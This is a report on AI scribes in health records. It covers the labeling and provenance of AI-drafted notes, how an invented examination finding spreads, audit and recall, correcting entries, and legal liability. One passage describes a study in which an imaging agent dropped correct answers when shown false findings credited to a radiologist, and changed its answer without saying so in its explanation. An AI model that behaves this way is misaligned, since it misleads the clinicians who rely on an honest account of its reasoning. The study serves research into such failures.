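| Used AI to verify the decision | 4.99 | 4.94 | 3.72 |
| Used AI as the main tool | 3.79 | 3.71 | 3.08 |

The same clinicians found generative AI moderately useful for making accurate assessments, so they seem to have viewed the tool more favorably than the colleague who relied on it.

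The participants reacted to a story about a medical decision, not to labeled chart entries. They were volunteers from one health system who answered in August and September 2024, and the stigma may have faded as AI became routine. Colleagues may also judge physicians less harshly for using an AI scribe, because the physician delegates the writing but still makes the decision. However, *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* found that members of the public rated physicians lower even for administrative uses of AI.

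If colleagues judge labeled notes this way, physicians have a reason to hide their AI use. Peers' opinions influence referrals, and a physician can avoid the label by pasting in text from a chatbot outside the EHR. Mandatory disclosure doesn't remove the penalty. *Unspectacular Feed* cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people who disclosed AI use were trusted less, whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. Physicians who disclose honestly would lose standing with their peers, while those who hide their AI use would keep their reputations and leave less reliable records.

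The hospital can reduce this incentive by having the software apply the label automatically, so that physicians don't have to report their own AI use. Providing an approved AI tool inside the EHR also gives physicians less reason to use an outside chatbot. Once most notes carry the label, readers can infer little from it about any one physician.

Showing what the physician checked should help too. In the Johns Hopkins study, using AI only to verify the physician's own decision recovered a little over half of the lost rating for clinical skill. Checking an AI's draft is a different task, but colleagues might give similar credit for it. However, physicians would then have a reason to claim checks they didn't make.

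### Where the false examination goes next

In their letter *AI Scribe Safety*, Sorin and Klang (2026) argue that researchers should follow AI-drafted notes after signing, because other people and programs copy, summarize and code them. The letter presents no new data, but the rash case shows how this process could work.

Two weeks after the call, the patient's family doctor copies the finding, but not its AI label, into a new note under "Previous examination". Coding software then reads the note and adds a diagnosis of dermatitis to the problem list. The code contains none of the wording, so a reader can't tell that the diagnosis is based on a description given over the telephone.

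Before the dermatology appointment, a summarizing program reads the note, the copy and the letter. It writes that "repeated examinations" have shown a scaly patch that isn't tender. All three texts come from one phone call, in which nobody mentioned tenderness. A triage program at the dermatology clinic then reads the summary and ranks the case as routine, partly because the patch is recorded as not tender, and the patient waits longer as a result.

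Some experimental evidence supports the summarizing step. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) took the records of 300 hospital patients and had one AI rewrite a passage in each. In one version, the AI also added a possible diagnosis that wasn't in the record. A second AI then summarized the hospital stay from each version.

The added diagnosis reappeared in 24.6% of the main model's summaries when it was one that often accompanies the patient's condition, and in 16.1% when it wasn't. For five other models, the rates ranged from 2.5% to 31.2%. Summaries that repeated the diagnosis almost always still presented it as a possibility rather than a fact. Standard measures of summary quality showed no detectable change, so a hospital that monitored only those scores would miss the repeated diagnoses.

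A clinician on the research team reviewed 24 of the cases and judged only 14 of the added diagnoses unsupported. Seven of those 14 reached the summary, and the clinician thought five of the seven were likely to lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. The sample is tiny. The false finding in the rash note is also stated as a fact, not a possibility, so it might spread more or less often than these diagnoses did.

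Software may be especially likely to accept errors in a signed note. A study by Omar and colleagues, described by the University of Nebraska Medical Center, tested 20 language models with 3.4 million prompts containing made-up medical information. The models accepted errors in realistic discharge notes more often than errors in social media conversations, according to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026).

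Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026), in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, found a similar pattern with AI agents that read medical images. Each agent answered a yes-or-no question from an image, then received a false finding presented either as the output of an image-analysis tool or as a sentence attributed to a radiologist. Claude Opus 5, the most advanced of the four models tested, abandoned a correct answer in one of 13 cases when the finding was presented as tool output and in 10 of 13 when it was attributed to a radiologist. In one case, it first described the patient's diaphragm as normally curved, then described the curve as lost, "in agreement with the reviewing radiologist", without mentioning in its explanation that it had changed its answer.

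The experiment can't show that the word "radiologist" made the claim more persuasive, because the two claims also arrived differently. The tool's output came as structured data, and only when the agent asked for it, while the claim attributed to a radiologist came as ordinary text. The experiment also used only 20 cases and four models, all from one company. Still, when an AI scribe invents a finding, the next program receives it as prose under a physician's name, which is the more persuasive of the two forms.

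### Why the label doesn't reach the letter

An AI label doesn't show where an entry's contents came from. If software drafts the referral letter, the letter gets its own label, and the dermatologist may assume that an AI only tidied up the wording of a real examination. If the physician reads the note and types the letter by hand, the letter accurately carries no label, because a person wrote it, but it still repeats the note's false finding.

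It is better to record which version of which earlier entries a new one draws on than to have it inherit their labels. Software can then trace an entry's sources when somebody needs them. If entries inherited labels, most of the chart would soon be labeled, including a careful specialist's letter that quotes one AI-drafted sentence. The EHR can record sources automatically whenever a user copies text, a program assigns a code or an AI writes a summary, but not when someone retypes a sentence, so the record will always have gaps.

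Derivation records would also prevent the error about "repeated examinations". A summarizing program could trace the note, the copy and the letter to one recording and count them as one observation. When the dermatologist examines the arm, that finding has a separate source, so it would count as a second, independent observation.

Provenance information is usually lost between organizations. The dermatologist's software probably can't open the hospital's provenance records, so the letter itself has to include the remark about the phone call.

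### What software should do with unreviewed text

A program that reads the chart can use an AI-written entry, ignore it or give it less weight. The AIAST code alone is a poor basis for the choice, since it covers checked and unchecked text alike. The program also needs the record of what a person reviewed, and the right choice depends on what an error would cost:

| Task | Sensible treatment of unreviewed AI text |
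|---|---|
| Warning about a drug allergy | Use it, but show that nobody has confirmed the allergy |
| Placing an order automatically | Wait until a person confirms the facts it depends on |
| Ranking referrals by urgency | Act on worrying findings, but don't let reassuring ones lower the priority |
| Summarizing the chart | Read the original notes and skip earlier AI summaries |

Treating a recorded allergy as real is the cautious choice, but it can still cause harm. A program that acts on a false aspirin allergy could delay treatment for a heart attack, so the warning should make the entry's source easy to check.

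The last row is based on another experiment by Liu and colleagues, who inserted AI summaries of earlier notes into the records until the summaries made up half the text. Another AI's summary of the hospital stay then scored 0.47 points lower for accuracy, on a five-point scale, than when the inserted text was copied snippets of the same length. Having an AI reword copied notes hardly changed how similar the summary of the stay was to the clinician's own. The lower accuracy therefore seems to come from what AI summaries contain or leave out rather than from AI wording. The effect was modest, about half the normal variation between two runs of the same model, but the original notes are in the chart anyway, so little is lost by skipping the summaries.

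Software can give unreviewed text less weight, but the weights should be based on measured error rates. If a hospital's own samples showed that 10% of unreviewed examination findings were false, compared with 2% of reviewed ones, a prediction program could use those rates. Without such measurements, the weights are guesses. It is also unclear whether telling a language model that a passage is unreviewed makes it more careful.

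### Research data and new models

Researchers who use medical records face the same choice on a larger scale. A study of how often physicians examine rashes would count the phone call as an examination. Excluding all labeled notes would remove that error but could bias the study. If 90% of a clinic's notes carry the label, the remaining 10% were written by physicians who avoid AI or are about patients who refused a recording, and neither group is likely to be typical. Researchers would do better to run the analysis with and without labeled notes and, if the results differ, check a sample against the recordings.

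AI developers also train new models on medical records. He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, tested what happens when AI writes those records. They trained a small language model on 216,307 real chest X-ray reports and had it write new ones. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model only on those reports, and repeated this for four generations. The number of different words in the reports fell from 12,078 to about 200. Masses, nodules and fractures no longer appeared in the sample of final reports they analyzed.

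In a second experiment, the model also received real X-rays, but its reports still got worse. The share of reports that listed "no acute findings" despite a serious abnormality rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. Invented findings stayed at about 20%, so the decline came mainly from omissions. Some of the results are hard to reconcile, because about 95% of the last generation's reports supposedly classified the image as normal and about 95% supposedly identified a collapsed lung.

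An effect this drastic is unlikely in hospitals. Each generation of models learned only from the previous generation's output, with no new patients and no physician correcting the text in between. Even the first models were weak. Two physicians who edited the discharge summaries had to rewrite 57% of the text when the model had learned from real summaries, and 88% by the last two generations. Real records change more slowly, and people keep adding new observations to them. The more plausible risk is a gradual loss of rare findings, which would barely show up in average quality scores.

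Mixing real reports into the training data helped, though not on every measure. He and colleagues tracked perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts real clinical text, so lower is better. After four generations, perplexity was 211.5 with no real reports, 8.2 when a quarter were real and 6.2 when three quarters were. But with a quarter real, the model still used only 43 different words, or 93 if the researchers first filtered out the AI reports least like real ones. Adding more AI-written reports made perplexity worse.

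Both remedies depend on knowing which reports people wrote. For this reason, He and colleagues call for persistent labels on AI content in health records and a minimum share of verified human text in training data. A hospital can also preserve a dated copy of its records from before it adopted AI drafting. Liu and colleagues used an older database partly because it offered an uncontaminated baseline. Such a copy still contains human copying errors and becomes less useful as treatments change, so developers will also need recent notes whose origin they can establish.

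## Keeping evidence for audit, recall and litigation

Anyone investigating a wrong entry months later can use only what the hospital or its vendor kept. The signed rash note contains the words "Not tender", but finding out how they got there requires the material used to produce the note. Many hospitals delete much of that material soon after the note is signed.

### What each kind of material can prove

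An AI scribe can leave eight kinds of material behind:

| Material | What it could prove about the rash note | Its main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Audio | Nobody mentioned tenderness | Takes time to play back and exposes the most private detail |
| Transcript | The language model had no basis for "Not tender" | May contain misheard words |
| First draft | The AI wrote the phrase, not the physician | Doesn't explain why |
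| Edits | The physician changed nothing | Can't show whether the physician read it |
| Prompt | The template had an examination heading even for phone calls | The same prompt may produce a different draft next time |
| Model version | Which other notes may have the same fault | Only helps if other notes also have a recorded version |
| Confidence values | How certain the software was of a word | A false statement can score high |
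| Audit log | The physician signed 20 seconds after opening the draft | Can't show attention |

The AI's first draft is probably the record most worth keeping. It takes up almost no space, and without it nobody can tell a mistake the AI made from one the physician typed in afterward. A saved prompt and model version can't replace it, because language models usually choose words partly at random and the vendor may have retired that version by the time anyone tries to reproduce the draft.

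Confidence values are the easiest to misread. A speech recognition score measures how clearly the software matched a sound to a word, and a language model's score measures how predictable a word was. "Not tender" is a stock phrase in skin examinations, so the model may have scored it highly even though it was false.

Some of this material never reaches the hospital. Abridge, which makes a widely used AI scribe, told KFF Health News that it monitors clinicians' edits, star ratings and written feedback after deploying a model. A hospital that wants the edits for its own investigations should require access to them in the contract.

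### What belongs in the legal health record

The legal health record is the set of documents that a hospital treats as its official account of a patient's care and releases when someone requests "the record". It includes the signed note. Medicare's hospital rule, 42 CFR 482.24(b), requires hospitals to keep medical records for at least five years. The records must also be accurate and accessible (Physicians Practice, 2026). The rule doesn't mention AI drafts or transcripts, so hospitals must decide what to do with them.

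Two lawyers at Epstein Becker Green differ on how to decide which AI material belongs in the record. James Flynn asks whether an AI output materially informed or documented a clinical decision. Under this test, a transcript that a physician consulted to decide on a drug dose might belong in the record, while one that nobody opened would not. Alaap Shah sorts the material into three categories. Content that a clinician reviewed goes in the record, drafts and advisory content follow a retention policy, and system logs and confidence values go in technical files.

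Shah's categories are easier to automate than Flynn's test, because software can assign them when it creates the material, while Flynn's test depends on what someone later did with it.

The lawyers also emphasize different risks. Shah wants a separate repository "showing that you managed the risk responsibly", which requires the hospital to keep enough material to show it. Flynn accepts that prompts and confidence scores can help an audit, but warns that keeping too much also creates risk in a lawsuit. Foley & Lardner's *AI Transcription Tools in Health Care* goes further, recommending that as little identifiable information be collected and kept as the purpose allows. It notes that a single visit can produce audio, a transcript, summaries, drafts and logs, each with its own rules on access, retention and disclosure.

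Moving a draft to a separate repository keeps the chart readable, but in a US lawsuit the other side can generally still request relevant material wherever the hospital stores it. Once a lawsuit is reasonably foreseeable, the hospital also has to stop deleting relevant material, even if its normal schedule calls for deletion.

### The case for deleting and the case for keeping

Many US hospitals appear to delete transcripts as soon as the note is final. IPCSG's *Digital Exhaust or Digital Gold?* (2025), a patient group's summary of an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, gives fear of malpractice suits as the main reason. This leaves time to edit the note, but the transcript is usually gone before a lawyer would file a case. The claim that most or all hospitals do this comes from conversations among colleagues and in professional networks, because hospitals haven't published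 their policies.

Deleting recordings also destroys evidence that would help the physician. If a patient claims that nobody mentioned a drug's side effects, a recording of the warning could end the dispute. The hospital can't know in advance which recordings will help it.

Privacy is a better reason to delete audio. A recording can contain remarks about relatives, money or drug use that a physician would not write down. Thompson Coburn's *Compliance considerations and practical guidance for deploying AI scribes in healthcare* also describes the risk that recording will continue after the visit ends. Canadian regulators question whether clinics need the audio. According to Mondaq's *What health organizations need to know about the new AI scribe guidelines*, Ontario's health privacy law requires clinics to limit what they record and to use less intrusive options where possible. Some products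 transcribe visits without keeping a recording, including one at the Permanente Medical Group that Parsons Behle's *Using AI to Enhance Clinical Documentation* describes.

Recent lawsuits mostly concern how hospitals made and shared recordings, so early deletion wouldn't have prevented them:

- **Sharp HealthCare.** In November 2025, a patient sued this San Diego health system, claiming that a clinic had recorded an appointment without consent. Becker's, in *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use*, reports that the patient learned of the recording by reading the visit notes. According to *Sharp HealthCare Sued Over AI Scribe, Patient Consent*, the complaint also says that the vendor kept the data for 30 days and couldn't delete it sooner.
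- **Dayton Children's Hospital.** A class action accuses this Ohio hospital of letting its vendor take recordings offsite and use them to improve its products, as Van Alstin reported in *Children’s hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* in November 2026.

The law firm Alston & Bird warns that complying with HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, is not a complete defense in such cases, because the claims rest on separate wiretapping and medical confidentiality statutes.

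Storing the recordings costs little. Compressed speech at 32 kilobits a second takes about 3 megabytes for a 13-minute visit, so a month with 10,000 visits would need about 31 gigabytes. Securing the recordings, answering requests for them and paying lawyers to review them would cost far more.

A sensible compromise is for the hospital to keep small, low-risk items as long as the note itself, including the first draft, the edits, the model version, the prompt template's ID and the times the note was opened and signed. The hospital can delete most audio and transcripts after a few months, which gives patients time to read their notes and object. It can keep a small random sample longer to measure error rates, if patients have agreed.

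The provenance record should still describe a source after the source is deleted. If the hospital deletes the audio of the rash call but keeps an entry reading "telephone call, audio only, deleted under policy", a later reader can still see that the AI had only audio to work from.

### The Washington ruling on visit recordings

An AI scribe was in use during Gail Renee Raphael's last telehealth visit with her primary care doctor in March 2026. She tried to obtain the recording, and the dispute went to a Washington State trial court. Law360's *When AI Listens, Are Patients Entitled To The Recording?* suggests that the case, *Raphael v. Mantei*, could be a sign of litigation to come.

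Washington patients can ask to examine or copy all or part of their "recorded health care information", according to the statute reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Patient's examination and copying*. An audio file of a medical visit appears to fit that phrase. But Washington State Legislature's *RCW 70.02.090* lets a provider refuse access to information that it compiled and uses "solely for litigation, quality assurance, peer review, or administrative purposes".

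The judge ruled for the clinic. The American Medical Association (AMA), which calls this one of the first such rulings in the country, reports that the judge found the audio served administrative purposes and was similar to handwritten notes. On this view, the recording is a temporary aid for writing the record, like the notes a doctor makes during a visit and later throws away.

A recording serves a similar purpose to a doctor's jottings, but it contains everything the doctor and patient said, not only what the doctor chose to write down. That includes facts the AI left out of the note, and the patient may have no other way to prove an omission.

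The ruling is narrow. It comes from a trial court, so it doesn't bind other courts, and it concerns an exception in one state's law. HIPAA separately gives patients a right of access to records that a provider uses to make decisions about patients, with no general exception for administrative purposes. The ruling also concerns a patient's request for a copy, so it doesn't settle whether the same patient could obtain the audio as evidence in a malpractice case. It doesn't stop a clinic from sharing a recording voluntarily. It is unclear whether Raphael has appealed.

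The word "solely" in the exception may matter most to other clinics in Washington. Using recordings to check the quality of notes should be safe, since the exception lists quality assurance. But a physician who replays a recording to decide on a treatment is using it for care, and a vendor that trains its models on recordings is using them for product development. Either use would give a future patient a stronger argument that the exception does not apply.

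A Washington clinic also needs a way to suspend automatic deletion. Health Information & the Law's *Medical Records Collection, Retention, and Access in Washington* explains that providers must keep existing records while a request for access or correction is pending. After the ruling, it is debatable whether a recording counts as such a record, but a clinic that deletes one while a patient is asking for it will have trouble defending the deletion in court.

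### What the rules on audit logs require

HIPAA's security rule, 45 CFR 164.312(b), requires health care organizations to have mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems containing electronic health information. Another part of the rule requires them to review those records regularly. The rule doesn't list the events to log, so a log can comply without showing which AI version wrote a draft or how long the physician had it open.

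The rule doesn't set a retention period for the logs either, but HIPAA requires organizations to keep certain security documentation for six years, and many keep their logs for the same period. Six years is a sensible minimum for an AI scribe's logs too, because an investigator may need them to reconstruct an event that nobody questioned at the time.

The EU's AI Act has more specific logging duties, but only for high-risk systems. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, in enough detail to help identify risks and monitor how the systems work. Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the organization using the system to keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise.

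An AI scribe that only writes up what people said probably isn't a high-risk system under the Act, whose list of high-risk uses includes emergency patient triage but not clinical documentation. A scribe can also be high-risk if it is a medical device that needs outside certification. Plain note-taking software is unlikely to need this, but a product that also suggests diagnoses or treatments could well need it. A vendor that adds such a feature in an update could change the hospital's logging duties.

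Under this year's amendments, these logging duties start on December 2, 2027, for the listed uses and on August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The six-month retention period will be short for medical records, because a false allergy entry can stay in a chart for years before anyone acts on it.

### Recalling a faulty version

Suppose that in early December 2026, the vendor of the AI scribe announces that version 4.2 records physical examinations that never happened. The hospital has 40,000 entries with an AI label and wants to find the ones that version 4.2 wrote.

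HL7's guide explains how to look up the provenance record of one known entry. A recall has to search in the opposite direction, from the software to its entries:

1. **Find the device.** The hospital searches for every Device resource with the scribe's client ID and reads the version numbers. The faulty release is `scribe-4-2`.
2. **Find all labeled entries.** It searches each type of resource for the AIAST code. This gives the total of 40,000.
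3. **Find the entries linked to the faulty version.** It searches for provenance records that name `scribe-4-2` and lists their targets. One record can cover many entries, so it counts the targets and not the records.
4. **Find the entries with no provenance record.** It compares the labeled entries with the targets of all the AI provenance records.

For observations, the first three searches could look like this:

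```
GET [base]/Device?identifier=scribe-client-01
GET [base]/Observation?_security=AIAST
GET [base]/Provenance?agent=Device/scribe-4-2&reason=AIAST
```

The results fall into three groups:

| Result | Entries | What the hospital can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance record names version 4.2 | 900 | The faulty version was involved |
| Provenance record names another version | 11,100 | Probably safe to set aside |
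| AI label only | 28,000 | An AI was involved, possibly version 4.2 |

The 28,000 entries comply with HL7's guide because provenance records are optional. But the label has no field for a version, so the hospital can't treat the entries as safe.

The hospital could make only a weak estimate of how many of the 28,000 entries without provenance records are affected. Version 4.2 wrote 7.5% of the entries with provenance records, and the same share of 28,000 would be 2,100, but the records aren't missing at random. Perhaps one clinic's software creates them and another's doesn't, and the second clinic used version 4.2 for everything.

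Even the 11,100 entries may be affected if the fault is in the language model, because an earlier version of the application may have used the same model. A hospital that recorded only the application's version could wrongly set those entries aside.

At 500 words each and 240 words a minute, reading all 28,000 entries would take about 970 hours, compared with 31 hours for the 900. Reviewers would also miss most of the errors, because an invented examination reads like a real one. Other data can narrow the search. Suppose the vendor's release history shows that version 4.2 ran at this hospital from November 2 to November 27, and the audit log places 7,000 of the drafts in that period. If the EHR lists 1,200 of those drafts as telephone visits, any of the 1,200 with a physical examination section is almost certainly wrong.

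That leaves 5,800 visits at which an examination could have taken place. The recordings would settle many of these cases, at least where the clinician described the findings aloud, but a vendor that deletes audio after 30 days has already started deleting the earliest ones. Physicians are unlikely to remember a routine examination from a month ago. The hospital can add a visible caution to these entries, saying that the software sometimes invented examinations and that nobody has confirmed this one. It shouldn't call the caution a correction, because most of the examinations may have taken place.

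The search also misses text that lost its label when someone copied it, and letters that other organizations received.

A hospital can avoid most of this by making provenance records compulsory in its own policy, which HL7's guide allows. For recalls, a record of just the software's version and the time of the draft would have been enough to sort all 40,000 entries. The scribe can record both when it creates the draft, but nobody can reliably add them a year later.

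### Correcting a signed entry

A week after the call, the physician notices the mistake in the rash note. The physician shouldn't overwrite it, because the dermatologist may already have acted on the original, and anyone reviewing that decision needs to see what the dermatologist saw. The chart should show the old text, clearly marked as wrong, beside a dated and signed correction:

> Correction, November 19, 2026, Dr. Lee: This was a telephone visit and nobody examined the skin. The patient described the rash as red and flaky, without blisters. Tenderness was not discussed.

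In FHIR, saving a change creates a new version of the entry, and a server that keeps history retains the old one. An observation with a wrong detail can be given the status "corrected", but the examination in the rash note never happened, so "entered-in-error" fits better. The physician can then record the patient's description as a separate entry. Programs that read the chart should ignore the withdrawn finding, but people should still be able to open it.

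Patients can request a correction. Under HIPAA's amendment rule, 45 CFR 164.526, a provider generally has 60 days to act on a request and can extend that once by 30 days. If it agrees, it must identify the affected records and attach or link the amendment. If it refuses, the patient can submit a statement of disagreement. Washington gives patients a similar right, and the Washington Medical Commission reminds practitioners that patients may have a concise statement of correction included in the record.

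The HIPAA rule also requires a provider that accepts an amendment to make reasonable efforts to inform anyone the patient names, as well as anyone it knows has the information and might harm the patient by relying on it. A provider that receives such a notice from another must amend its own records. These duties follow from a patient's request, but a hospital that finds the error itself should do the same, since the danger to the patient doesn't depend on who noticed it.

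Finding the copies is often the hardest part. HIPAA requires providers to keep an account of some disclosures, but not those made for treatment, so the letter to the dermatologist may not be listed. The hospital can search for provenance records that list the note or the call recording as a source, then check the audit log and the records of outgoing faxes and messages. It should also search its own system for anything that software derived from the note, such as a diagnosis on the problem list.

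The notice to the dermatologist should quote the false sentence, give the correction and ask for a reply. A corrected letter without an explanation could end up in the file beside the old one, leaving a reader to guess which is right. The hospital should record who received the notice, when, and whether they acknowledged it. Someone should phone the dermatologist if the wrong finding could affect care already under way, such as how soon the patient is seen.

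## Who answers for an error in a signed record

Suppose the correction to the rash note comes too late. The patch on the patient's arm was tender because the skin was infected. The dermatology clinic ranked the referral as routine, partly because of the words "Not tender". By the time anyone examined the arm, the infection had spread and the patient needed hospital treatment. The patient could sue the physician who signed the note, the hospital that employs the physician, and the company that makes the AI scribe.

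Healthcare Dive reports that there are no public malpractice cases tied to AI scribes, though some may be coming, because these suits move slowly. With no past outcomes to consult, lawyers for now have to reason from general negligence and product law, which in the United States varies by state.

### The clinician who signed

To win a malpractice claim, which is a claim of negligence, the patient has to prove that the physician owed them a duty of care and fell below the standard of a reasonably careful physician, and that this failure caused an injury. The duty is clear here, and the breach is fairly easy to argue because the physician knew the visit took place by telephone, yet opened a note describing an examination and signed it twenty seconds later.

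Causation is harder to prove. The patient has to show that the dermatology clinic would have seen them sooner if the letter had been accurate. If the clinic would have ranked the referral as routine anyway, the careless signature caused no harm that a court can compensate. The patient could also argue that the physician should have asked about tenderness during the call. That would be a mistake in the care itself, and the patient could sue over it even if the physician had written the whole note. The false sentence would still matter as evidence, because it suggests that the physician had checked.

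The sentence also damages the physician's defense. A physician rarely remembers one phone call two years later, so the note is usually the best evidence of what happened. Once the patient proves that one finding is invented, the jury has a reason to doubt the rest of the note.

Most commentators hold the signer responsible. *Your AI scribe is saving you time* (Shryock, 2026), in the trade magazine Medical Economics, repeats the magazine's earlier conclusion that the physician who signs carries the liability in nearly every scenario. Some lawyers cite the "captain of the ship" doctrine, under which the physician in charge answers for errors they could have caught. The comparison is a bit loose because courts developed the doctrine for surgeons and the people assisting them in the operating room. Many states have since limited or dropped it. A patient doesn't need the doctrine in the rash case,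 because signing a false note without reading it can itself be negligent.

State medical boards, which license physicians, can discipline them for inadequate records even if nobody was hurt. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents these boards, said in 2024 guidance that physicians are responsible for how they use AI and accountable for harm that results. A board is unlikely to revoke a license over a single bad note, but it might investigate if a log showed that a physician had signed hundreds of notes without reading them.

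When an insurer pays a malpractice settlement on behalf of a physician named as a defendant, it must also report the payment to the National Practitioner Data Bank. Hospitals consult this federal database before they allow a physician to practice.

### The Texas duty to review

A Texas law, Senate Bill 1188, lets a practitioner use AI for diagnostic purposes only if the practitioner reviews all records created with AI. The Legislature left the details to the Texas Medical Board's medical records standards, so the act doesn't specify how closely or for how long the practitioner must read the records.

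The version of the bill that the Texas Legislature first considered was stricter. It covered AI used for "diagnostic or other purposes" and required the practitioner to ensure that the information was accurate for that patient before it went into the record. The final act dropped the words "or other", so the review duty, like the disclosure rule, probably doesn't cover an AI scribe that only writes up a conversation.

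A physician can easily cross this boundary by accident. If the scribe in the rash case also suggested a diagnosis of contact dermatitis, the physician would be using AI for diagnostic purposes. The act would then require a review of "all records created with artificial intelligence", which might include the note as well as the suggestion.

The attorney general can seek up to $5,000 for each negligent violation in a year and up to $25,000 for each knowing or intentional one. After three violations, the licensing agency can suspend or revoke a license. The act does not give patients a right to sue, but a patient's lawyer could still cite a violation as evidence of carelessness.

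### The employer

A hospital answers for the negligence of its employees at work, even if its managers did nothing wrong. The patient has to prove that the physician was negligent and was an employee doing their job. Many physicians at US hospitals are independent contractors, and the patient then usually has to show that the hospital presented the physician as one of its own.

The hospital can also be negligent itself, in how it chose, tested or supervised the software. Medical Economics (2025) lists validation, training, consent procedures and auditing among a hospital's duties. The relevant facts are in the hospital's own files: the pilot results, training records and any complaints about the scribe. If another physician had reported an invented telephone examination in October and nobody had acted on the report, the patient would have a strong case against the hospital for what happened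 in November.

Experts who spoke to Healthcare Dive recommend that hospitals choose products centrally, set deadlines so that clinicians review notes while they remember the visit, repeat the training whenever the software changes, and keep auditing after the pilot ends. These precautions would also help in court. A hospital should be careful not to promise more than it does. If its policy requires physicians to compare every note with the transcript but its schedule leaves no time for this, the patient's lawyer can use the policy to show that the hospital knew about the risk.

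Signing times can hurt the employer more than the physician. One record signed in twenty seconds looks like a lapse by one person, but if the whole department signs that quickly and managers had hospital data showing it, the problem seems to be how the hospital runs its clinics.

### The software maker

The patient has no contract with the scribe's maker, so a US claim would have to rest on negligence or product liability. The patient would need to prove that a defect in the software, or the company's failure to warn about a known danger, caused the injury. Courts disagree about whether software counts as a product. There is also no official safety standard to compare the scribe with. *Liability Risks of Ambient Clinical Workflows With Artificial Intelligence* (Gerke, Simon and Roman, 2025) notes that current AI transcription tools aren't regulated medical devices in the United States.

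The software company's best defense is that a physician signed the note. The company can argue that it supplied a draft, told its customers to check every draft, and had no control over a physician who didn't. The patient's best answer would be evidence that the company knew its software was adding false examinations to notes of phone calls and kept selling it. That evidence, which includes error reports from other hospitals, helps only if the hospital can show which version of the software produced the note.

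Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told Physicians Practice (2026) that liability now falls mainly on physicians and hospitals. Gerke's team held six focus groups with surgeons in the United States and Europe. The surgeons were very skeptical about holding manufacturers liable in most situations, which is a little surprising because they would otherwise be liable themselves.

Contracts shift more of the cost to the user. According to Shryock, vendors typically limit their liability for documentation errors. Suppose the hospital settles with the patient for $600,000 and its contract caps the vendor's liability at $50,000. The hospital bears at least $550,000, even if everyone agrees that the software invented the finding. The cap doesn't bind the patient, who never signed the contract, but it often determines who ultimately pays.

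Hospitals can negotiate who bears the losses from an error. Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, call licensing agreements an important way for health care organizations to limit their risk. The clauses are confidential, as *A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption* notes, so it is hard to know what a good deal looks like. A hospital could reasonably ask the vendor to cover losses from any statement that has no source in the recording. The vendor has the most control over such errors, and the hospital can prove them with the first draft and the transcript. The contract should also require the vendor to carry insurance, because a start-up may no longer exist when the case reaches court.

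### The new European product rules

European patients will soon find it easier to hold the software maker liable. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, explicitly treats software, including cloud software, as a product. It covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. The rash call took place on November 12, so the directive wouldn't help that patient even if the clinic were in the EU. A later update that substantially changes the same scribe could bring it under the new rules.

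Under the directive, the patient doesn't have to prove that the company was careless. They have to prove that the software was defective, that they suffered harm, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Several provisions make this easier to prove when the evidence is in the company's hands:

- **Disclosure.** If the patient makes a plausible case, the court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes a defect.
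- **Complexity.** If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the patient shows that they are likely.
- **Contracts.** The company can't limit its liability toward the injured person by contract.
- **Other people's mistakes.** The company owes the patient full compensation even if someone else's error contributed to the harm.

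The last provision weakens the physician's signature as a defense for the AI scribe's maker. A French or German patient could recover full damages from the maker even if the physician signed without reading the record, and the maker would then have to seek a share from the physician or the hospital.

The patient could still lose. The company might argue that nobody is entitled to expect an error-free draft, because the product includes a physician's check. But courts have to consider reasonably foreseeable use, and it is quite foreseeable that busy physicians will skim. The company might also argue that the note is information, which the directive doesn't treat as a product. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ruled under the old directive that a newspaper wasn't a defective product even though its health column gave harmful advice about horseradish. A scribe differs from a newspaper because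 the patient would be complaining about the software that wrote the text, but no court has tested this distinction.

Hospitals and physicians remain subject to national malpractice law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on fault-based claims involving AI but withdrew it in 2025.

### Billing for services that never happened

An invented sentence can also end up in a claim for payment. The main US law on this is the False Claims Act, which covers claims to Medicare and other federal programs. The government has to prove that someone "knowingly" submitted a materially false claim. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, and the government doesn't need to prove intent to cheat.

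The invented skin examination might not change the bill. Since 2021, the level of an office visit has depended on the difficulty of the medical decisions or the time spent, not on how many body parts the physician examined. Other invented entries directly increase the bill. Suppose the scribe adds "counseled on quitting smoking for five minutes" to the notes of patients who smoke, coding software turns the sentence into a billable service worth $15, and the clinic submits 1,000 such claims. The clinic has collected $15,000 too much. Under the False Claims Act, it could owe three times that amount, plus a penalty of at least about $14,000 per claim, which adds about $14 million. Courts can reduce penalties that are grossly out of proportion, but many defendants settle because of the threat alone.

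The clinic's liability depends on what it knew. If the physicians read the notes and overlooked the sentence, the clinic made an honest mistake and has to repay the money, generally within 60 days of identifying the overpayment. If the audit log shows that they signed hundreds of notes within seconds, the government can argue reckless disregard. The government's case is stronger still if an internal audit found the problem in March and the clinic was still billing for the counseling in June. Employees can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the proceeds, so a medical coder who notices the pattern has a reason to report it.

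Vendors may also be liable, because the law covers anyone who causes a false claim to be submitted. In 2017 the EHR company eClinicalWorks agreed to pay $155 million to settle allegations that it had misrepresented what its software could do, and so caused customers to claim federal incentive payments they weren't entitled to. A company that knew its AI scribe recorded billable services that never took place could face a similar argument. No court seems to have decided such a case yet.

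### The Sharp HealthCare suit and others like it

The first real disputes over AI scribes concern consent to recording. These claims are easier to bring than malpractice claims, because a patient doesn't have to show that anyone gave them the wrong treatment.

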